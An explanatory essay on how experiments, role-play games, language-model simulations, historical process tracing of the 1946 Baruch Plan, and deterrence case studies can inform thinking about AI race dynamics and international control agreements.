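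## Experiments and role-play

A game theorist has to assume both what the players stand to gain and how they will behave. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the gains, usually by paying real money, and watches what people do. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions that differ in a single rule, any systematic difference in behaviour must come from that rule. An experiment can show whether people facing a model's payoffs choose as the model predicts, but it can't show what the true payoffs of the AI race are.

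### A disaster with a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups can avoid a shared disaster when they don't know how much effort is enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had ten poker chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep each chip or contribute it to a joint project. Each contributed chip, whatever its value, paid €0.05 to every member of the group. The €0.10 chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the €1 chips for removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions never mentioned the climate.

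If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but the pledges were not binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

These payoffs create a stag hunt. If all ten students contribute 15 chips, they just reach the threshold of 150. A student who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15.25, because the group falls short. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no student can reach the threshold alone.

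In another version, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the students had contributed. The group did best by contributing all 200 chips, which removed the risk. But a student who held back ten expensive chips saved €10, gave up €0.50 in returns, and raised the probability of disaster from zero to 10%, which added an expected loss of €1.50. These incentives made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the model predicted that nobody would contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran both versions with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

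| Version | Average target proposed | Average pledge per student | Average group contribution | Groups that escaped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but still failed, one student had contributed far less than promised.

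The students pledged the most but contributed the least when they didn't know the threshold. Around four in five of them fell short of their pledges, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold contributed at least what they had pledged. Pledges were therefore a misleading guide to which groups would succeed. The model correctly predicted the collapse in cooperation but underestimated how much individuals would contribute. Only about 30% contributed nothing, and slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap ones.

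Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries agreed on the goal of limiting warming to 2°C but pledged too little to meet it. They concluded that fear of catastrophe cannot sustain a treaty while the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain, so negotiators should change the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining.

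In a follow-up experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide, with a sharp change in between. Better science may therefore do little for a treaty until it narrows the range enough, and then help a great deal. Still, groups that face an uncertain threshold seem to cooperate more than groups that face none, according to the literature review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

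This is a problem for models of AI pacing such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which both firms can see the safety threshold. Governments could agree on their own limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power, but disaster would not necessarily begin at that limit. A country that slightly exceeded it would lose little unless the agreement included penalties.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished the game. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose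 unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who had advanced further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

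The incentives are easier to see in the expected earnings from a nine-round race:

| Expected earnings of one player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the players face no dilemma. At higher maximum risks, mutual recklessness hurts both players, but a single unsafe round still beats a rival who never responds. Under these rules, a player therefore gains by being slightly less careful than the other.

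Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both levels.

The researchers then added the 10% version, in which players chose unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this figure, because the researchers ran the three versions months apart with rather different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions are no longer statistically significant.

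The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would choose unsafe roughly doubled. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. This effect appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen safe, and it narrowly reached statistical significance in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as proof of cause and effect.

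A player who is behind may take risks without being afraid. Under these rules, a player who expects to lose should always choose unsafe, because it pays more in every round and losers never suffer a setback. The setback harms only the player who took the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is that one developer's recklessness could hurt everyone. The players could not talk, make pledges or inspect each other's work, so the experiment cannot show whether a pacing agreement would survive. It does suggest that people match a rival's recklessness even when the danger to themselves is high.

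### Language models in the same race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. The human average was 56%, and GPT-5.4-nano came closest with 54%.

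A model can match the human average without behaving like people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. GPT-5-nano followed just three of them in 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 only ever followed two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted no pattern, although its average was close to the human one.

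Claude Opus 5 was far more sensitive to the maximum risk than people were. It almost always chose unsafe when that risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This sensitivity resembled the theoretical predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han, who simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. In its main setting, the simulation predicted unsafe choices 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. It came close to human behaviour only when the researchers greatly reduced how much a strategy's success affected its spread.

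A few words in the instructions could greatly change how a model played. Among the models tested for this, telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Models may also fail to track the state of the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. Pham and colleagues ran this check only on Qwen, which was not one of the seven models they compared with people.

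The differences between models are just as large in other games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. On average, the models failed to choose the action best for everyone in 39% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

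An analyst who used a language model to stand in for a government or company could therefore get almost any answer by choosing the right model. These studies are more useful for learning about the models themselves, which matters if AI agents start to negotiate or make decisions for people.

### Intelligence Rising

Players in a laboratory experiment can make only the moves the experimenter allows, whereas people in a role-play can try almost anything. Intelligence Rising is a role-play of the race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the game's three senior facilitators, who also helped design it, describe 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

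Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams that represented the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represented two years. Every team negotiated with the others, then chose up to two policy actions of any kind and decided which AI research to fund. Teams could keep their choices secret. The facilitator worked out the combined consequences of their choices, sometimes by rolling dice, and told the players how the world had changed. Many games ended when someone deployed AI powerful enough to transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a dice roll then helped determine whether it was safe.

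The facilitators saw many patterns recur across games. The companies raced each other, and told governments how important safety was while often neglecting it themselves. American companies sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Teams stole each other's research, and in quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. States rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI together, and when they did, somebody usually cheated. No team that was ready to deploy its most advanced AI ever delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always explicitly offered the option to delay. The better endings nearly always involved cooperation between rivals, and often a pause before AI reached that level.

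The games are most useful for finding moves and events that the mathematical models leave out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind can only try to catch up. In Intelligence Rising, it can also steal the leader's work or persuade its government to bomb a data centre. The American team can lose an election partway through an agreement, and the new president might then abandon the agreement. A treaty drafter could use a list of these possibilities without knowing how likely each one is.

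The facilitators' observations are much weaker evidence of how often these things would happen than a controlled trial would be. The same people designed the rules, judged the players' actions, remembered what happened and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. To find recurring patterns, each of the three wrote down impressions from memory and from these records, and they then grouped their notes in a discussion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and had a colleague who had not run any games lead the process.

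Some of the findings also follow from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then observed that governments were usually too slow. When states signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea. The players were also atypical, since many already worked on AI or were training to. All but one of the 35 in-person games took place in Europe or the United States, so the Chinese government's behaviour was largely what Western players imagined it to be.

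A controlled trial could answer a narrower question, such as whether inspections reduce cheating. The organisers would randomly assign groups to games with or without inspectors, keep everything else the same, and have someone who didn't know which groups had inspectors count the violations. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether cheating was common because agreements are fragile or because cheating makes the game more exciting. Other researchers have directly tested a separate question, whether role-play can forecast the outcomes of real conflicts.

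### From the laboratory to the world

These experiments usually use students as subjects. Barrett and Dannenberg listed 20 comparable studies, and 19 of them used students. The students' field of study can affect the result. In *The games economists play*, economics students who had to share money with another player offered £2.83 on average, while arts and science students offered nearly £5.

Officials often react to experiments much as other people do, though they may differ from students in experience, age and temperament. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the treatment had a significantly different effect on the two groups in only 19 of his 162 comparisons. This result survived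 many of their checks when they reanalysed the data. More recently, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found them similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

Kertzer compared the effects of changing a condition, not overall levels of behaviour. The contrast between known and uncertain thresholds is therefore more likely to hold for diplomats than is the exact number of chips that students contributed. But a comparison with too few officials can miss a real difference, and few of these experiments resemble a negotiation over a dangerous technology.

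Where officials do differ, they can be less like the calculating players of game theory. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) asked experienced policy and business leaders to play a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive offer. The leaders rejected low offers even more often than students and the general public did. LeVeck and colleagues concluded that countries will judge global agreements partly by whether they seem fair. An AI treaty that left one country permanently behind might therefore fail even if that country would be safer with it.

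Small stakes are harder to correct for. In the AI race experiment, a setback cost a player little more than £2, and players kept their £2 participation fee regardless. Their indifference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% is weak evidence of how a company that might go bankrupt, or a government whose citizens might die, would act. Larger stakes could make people more careful or make the prize harder to resist. Officials also risk their own careers and other people's lives and money, which no laboratory payment can imitate.

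The details analysts choose when they write a scenario can decide its outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg chose a range of 100 to 200 chips for the uncertain threshold, and their own follow-up showed that players can cooperate when the range is narrower. Fernández Domingos and Han told their players that they were competing for "technological supremacy", which may have encouraged them to race. The best remedy is to vary such details and check whether the result holds. Barrett and Dannenberg argue in EfD's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* that real negotiations are more complex than their game but share its basic incentive problem. Their claim is plausible for climate change, where countries had already promised more than they were delivering. Researchers have no comparable record of pledges and performance for checking such a claim about AI.

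Another remedy is to look for the same behaviour in historical records. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany after the First World War. The archives show real officials negotiating over real stakes, but researchers cannot rerun those negotiations with one condition changed.

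## What a single historical case can show: the Baruch Plan

Historians can study a negotiation's records to investigate why it ended as it did. In 1946, the United States had the only atomic bombs. It offered to give them up in stages under the Baruch Plan, named after the chief American negotiator, Bernard Baruch. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries went on to build thousands of bombs. People who have studied the failure blame Soviet ambitions, the plan's terms, American secrecy, domestic politics or bad timing.

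### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher breaks an explanation into a chain of causes and checks each link against documents, testimony and dates. For example, if harsh American terms drove Stalin to build his own bomb, he must have learned of the terms before he gave the order. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a study of Soviet cables by the historian David Holloway, dates the start of Stalin's crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his terms. The explanation is therefore false, even if a researcher finds many angry Soviet speeches about the terms. The terms could still explain why Stalin rejected the plan, but that is a separate claim and harder to test.

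Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another. Political scientists have names for the main possibilities. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume a hypothesis that starts out 50% likely and has one rival.

| Kind of evidence | Chance of finding it if the hypothesis is true | Chance of finding it if the rival is true | Probability of the hypothesis if it turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
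|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop test | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

A hoop test can eliminate a hypothesis but does little to confirm it. A murderer must have been in town on the night of the murder, so a suspect who was abroad is innocent, but thousands of innocent people were in town too. A smoking gun is strong evidence for a hypothesis, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. An innocent person would have great trouble explaining why they were holding the murder weapon, but few murderers are caught holding it, so a suspect found without it could still be guilty. A straw in the wind fits two competing hypotheses almost equally well. Most public statements by governments are straws in the wind, because a government that wants a treaty and one that only wants to look peaceful will make similar speeches.

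### Counterfactual reasoning

To say that one thing caused another usually implies that the second would not have happened without the first. A historian tests this by imagining the case with one thing changed and using evidence about people's aims and beliefs to work out what they would have done. The change should be small and plausible. For example, Truman could easily have picked a negotiator other than Baruch.

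The summary of Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) suggests a more ambitious counterfactual, that there might have been no Cold War if Dean Acheson, the American official who led the push for international control, had succeeded. But growing hostility between the superpowers helped to defeat the proposal, so a world in which Acheson succeeded would probably have been friendlier to begin with. That friendliness, rather than the agreement, might have prevented the Cold War.

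A change of president is easier to specify. Steil's *Was the Cold War Inevitable* examines the film-maker Oliver Stone's claim that there would have been no Cold War if Democratic leaders had kept Henry Wallace as vice president in 1944. Wallace would then have become president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. Supporting this claim requires evidence that Stalin would have responded differently to Wallace, as well as evidence that Wallace wanted peace.

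### From Bohr's appeals to the vote

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began lobbying for international control before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before an arms race began. He left open how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest recent study of the case, reports that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but that Roosevelt had mainly concluded Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill said Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes".

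Two leading American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, took up the idea that September. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Bush later went further and proposed a staged plan that would end with the United States giving up its bombs.

Governments moved quickly after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration in November, and the Soviet Union joined the effort at a conference in Moscow in December. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts how the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. That month a committee under Acheson began working out an American position, with advice from a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power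 company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could keep safer facilities, such as power stations, under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would share information and hand over its facilities in stages, and give up its bombs last. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the report deliberately set no penalties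 for cheating, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, had no such qualms. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He demanded guaranteed punishment for violators and wanted to stop countries from using their veto in the UN Security Council to escape it. OSTI considers this his one major change to the report. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he left uranium mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

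Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

Neither side moved far. In December, the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but that fails a hoop test, since 12 countries took part and the council had only 11 members.) The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

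### Five explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet interests | Private orders to build a bomb whatever the UN decided | A private Soviet offer to stop in return for concessions |
| The plan's terms | A warmer Soviet response to milder terms | Soviet rejection of every version |
| American secrecy | Officials who opposed concessions because they lacked facts that others had | Equally strong opposition from the well informed |
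| Domestic politics | Leaders who privately favoured a concession but feared Congress or the voters | Private views as tough as public ones |
| Timing | Soviet interest in a deal that faded before June 1946 | A firm Soviet commitment to the bomb before any offer |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, domestic politics may have produced the terms, and the terms may have given Stalin a further reason to refuse.

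### Soviet interests

The evidence is strongest for the first explanation. Stalin's programme began before the commission existed and continued throughout the talks. But the American programme continued too, and a government can build a weapon as insurance and still be willing to trade it away, so this does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal.

The cables that Holloway studied come from Stalin's personal files, and most date from the last three months of 1946. On 7 November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed that the Soviet Union call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later. A researcher who had only this exchange might conclude that Stalin was willing to accept inspectors.

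Other documents suggest another motive. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, had warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking them on this point, and he wanted to place the inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The offer is therefore consistent with wanting an agreement or with wanting to win the argument. In his study for the Wilson Center, Holloway leans towards the second reading. He points out that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack Baruch's plan while presenting a reasoned alternative.

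The closest thing to conclusive evidence is a remark that Gromyko made forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." This recollection is weaker evidence than an order from 1946 would be, and it can support two explanations. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Or he may have wanted one because he expected them to keep theirs, like a distrustful player in a stag hunt. Either motive would have led him to act the same way in 1946, but only the second might have allowed him to accept a credible American offer to disarm.

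### The plan's terms

Wu faulted the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. A similar criticism appears in more recent work on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and others which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

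Soviet officials certainly objected on these grounds. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on the plan why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice. Henry Wallace, by now Truman's commerce secretary, similarly observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the secrecy of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

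It is less clear that Baruch's own changes were decisive. *Pravda*'s main complaint, that the Americans would disarm last, applied equally to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Baruch did add the dispute over the veto and spent much of his effort on it, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto irrelevant. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to threaten war, and no voting rule would stop them. Restoring the original report would therefore have removed the dispute over the veto, but not the bigger one over the Americans disarming last.

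American officials had also tried a looser approach. The State Department's plan for the Moscow conference of December 1945 allowed the parties to start one stage before completing the previous one. Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the problem, which required him to give up very little, and his scientists kept working on the bomb. This is only weak evidence against the view that milder terms would have worked, because the Americans still offered no early end to their monopoly.

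Any order of stages favoured one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets while the United States still had bombs, and under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before it could be confident that nobody else was making any. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin would probably have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to his regime's survival. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, better drafting could not have solved the problem, though nobody tested this by offering a more balanced sequence.

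### Secrecy and domestic politics in Washington

Secrecy could have damaged the talks by making Stalin suspicious or by misleading the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe say only that it may have contributed to mistrust. Soviet spies had already penetrated the American project, so Stalin knew much of what the Americans were hiding, although he may still have resented the secrecy.

The evidence that secrecy misled American officials is better. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Groves was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which he would not discuss. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could find the uranium, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves effectively. Truman accepted Groves's view, so he had little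 reason to trade away a monopoly he expected to last.

Groves's secrecy also kept the American armed forces from knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. When Lilienthal told Truman the true size of the stockpile in 1947, the president was visibly shocked.

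Domestic politics helps to explain why Baruch got the job. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. About 70% of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that the United States could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring then reduced public support for sharing anything in February 1946. Truman soon regretted his choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, so vanity may have shaped the American terms as well.

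Secrecy and domestic politics help explain why the Americans offered so little, but they do not establish that Truman wanted to offer more and politics prevented him. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 his administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Secrecy and domestic politics also do not show how Stalin would have answered a better offer.

### Timing

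Relations between the superpowers deteriorated quickly in early 1946. In February and March alone, the spy scandal broke, the American diplomat George Kennan sent a telegram warning against cooperation, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Baruch presented his plan three months later, which is consistent with the view that the Americans acted too late.

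To prevent the arms race from starting, they would have had to act before autumn 1945. That September, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for a direct approach to Moscow. He warned that without a full partnership, the Soviet Union would begin a secret and desperate arms race, according to OSTI. Stalin's crash programme had already started by then, although an offer that autumn might conceivably have stopped the race.

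The offer Bohr proposed in 1944 would have reached Stalin before he made that commitment, and before the Americans had shown the world what a bomb could do. It is the most interesting missed chance, but also the hardest to assess, because Roosevelt and Churchill never made the offer and Stalin never had to answer it. The Soviet Union had already begun a bomb project during the war, which is a reason to doubt that the offer would have worked, but that project was far smaller than the one it pursued after Hiroshima.

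### What the case establishes

One case is enough to prove that something is possible. American officials considered in detail whether to surrender their country's most powerful weapon to an international body, and a version of the idea became official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was written in the belief that its plan could work. They are less sure about Truman's belief in the plan, and think Baruch was at best weakly committed. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed his version as a propaganda ploy. The case therefore shows that radical proposals can win serious support within a government, but not that the United States would have carried this one out.

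A case can also show a mechanism at work. Groves's control of information let him win arguments about the length of the American monopoly, even though his estimate was badly wrong. This is useful to know even if secrecy did not decide the outcome.

The case cannot show whether better terms would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that if one cause had been removed, the others would still have been enough to produce it. They think only very different circumstances could have led to agreement, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, equal military power on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the separate causes is uneven. There is a good case that Stalin's aims were enough to defeat the plan. It is much harder to show that American politics alone would have defeated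 it, because Stalin never accepted a plan and so Congress never had to decide whether to approve one.

Agreement would not have guaranteed success either. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs but still suitable for power stations. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it never worked as intended. A treaty that relied on it might have collapsed within a few years.

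### One failure and an incomplete record

Zaidi and Dafoe admit that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. Suppose one historian thinks the plan had a 5% chance of success and another thinks it had a 40% chance. Someone who initially found the two equally credible should, after learning that the plan failed, put only 61% on the pessimist's estimate. Choosing to study the plan because it failed also makes it harder to generalise from it about how often such efforts succeed.

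Zaidi and Dafoe address this by relying less on the final outcome and more on the many decisions along the way. This gives them far more to examine, but the decisions aren't independent. Stalin dominated Soviet policy throughout, so ten Soviet refusals may provide little more evidence about the chances of agreement than one.

The Soviet side of the record is also thin. Holloway notes in *Sources for Stalin and the Bomb* that Western scholars wrote extensively about Soviet nuclear policy during the Cold War but had little to work from. He told the Nuclear Museum that his early work relied on official statements, vague military writings and information from the US government, until sources began to open in the late 1980s. Zaidi and Dafoe mostly study the American side for this reason, and the book they recommend as the most detailed and reliable, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, reached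 its second edition in 1988. Gaps like these weaken hoop tests in particular. The absence of a document counts against a hypothesis only if, were the hypothesis true, someone would have written the document, kept it and let historians see it. No one has found a private Soviet offer to stop building the bomb, but this is weaker evidence that none was made than it would be if all the archives were open.

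Hindsight makes the failure look more certain than it may have seemed at the time. Anyone who knows about the Cold War will notice the spy scandal and Kennan's telegram, but may overlook that in December 1946 the UN General Assembly's main political committee unanimously backed an arms reduction resolution containing most of Molotov's wording. Historians can partly correct for this by asking what well-informed people expected before they knew the outcome, although those people also disagreed. In 1946, some of the ablest scientists in the United States thought that international control could work, while Groves saw only two options, an enforceable ban on atomic weapons or permanent American supremacy. The arms race that followed ruled out both, but it does not show how Stalin would have responded to Bohr's proposal.

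## Selection effects in the record of crises and treaties

Researchers collect many cases because one failed negotiation cannot show how often such efforts succeed. But governments choose which crises to start and which treaties to sign, and their reasons often affect the outcomes. Researchers who overlook this can draw the wrong lesson from an accurate count.

### Thirty-four successes or two

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which a defending state threatened to fight for a country that a challenger had threatened. They judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of them, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of the same crises, accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

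Yet both pairs agreed that success meant the challenger held back because the defender had persuaded it that the consequences of going ahead would be unacceptable. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, describes how they came to such different results. Huth and Russett counted a crisis if actions or official statements showed that some of the challenger's leaders were at least considering force. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted documents or other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to fight. They excluded the Moroccan crisis of 1911, for instance, because they thought Germany had never seriously considered attacking France.

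Huth and Russett replied that anyone who judges intentions needs explicit rules that don't depend on the known outcome, and that Lebow and Stein had none. The criticism is fair, because a historian who knows that an attack never came can easily conclude that nobody intended one.

If Lebow and Stein were right, a threat to defend another country almost never works once a crisis has begun. The one clear success they found was an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and Huth and Russett pointed out that even that was a threat to cut off economic aid, not to fight.

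Lebow and Stein also disagreed with Huth and Russett about the outcome of a crisis that both pairs accepted as a case. In 1938 Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, Britain and France hinted that they would fight, and at Munich they let him take part of the country without a war. Lebow and Stein at first called this a partial success for deterrence, while Huth and Russett called it a failure. Fearon thinks that the threats and the concessions both helped prevent the attack.

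### The argument over case studies

In the January 1989 issue of *World Politics*, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal had criticised the use of crises as evidence more broadly. They were responding to several books that used case studies to argue that rational deterrence theory had failed. In its simplest form, this theory holds that a challenger weighs the gains from attacking against the costs, so it is less likely to attack if it expects the defender to fight.

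Achen and Snidal's most damaging objection concerned the choice of cases. A crisis begins only after deterrence has already failed to some extent, because the challenger has made a threat or moved its troops. A study of crises therefore leaves out countries that nobody threatened, including those that potential attackers left alone out of fear. It is like judging how well door locks work by visiting only houses that burglars have tried to enter. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, recall that Achen and Snidal counted this kind of bias among the "inferential felonies" of case research.

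Achen and Snidal still gave case studies an important role. Historians who know a crisis well can notice which factors matter, propose generalisations for theorists to explain, and supply the background knowledge that a statistical test needs. On this view, however, they cannot test the theory with a handful of crises. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, quoted some of these concessions in their reply, including the line that "analytic theory cannot do without case studies".

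George and Smoke had written one of the best-known collections of such cases, and they thought Achen and Snidal's theory offered little to policymakers. It could not predict the outcome of an individual crisis, because nobody had specified how to measure the quantities in it. It also left out positive inducements, and that a challenger usually has several ways to test a defender and can look for one with an acceptable risk. George and Smoke also stressed equifinality, meaning that different causes can lead to the same outcome. One challenger may attack because it doubts the defender's promise, and another because it believes the promise but is desperate, so a single law that covers both is unlikely to be much use.

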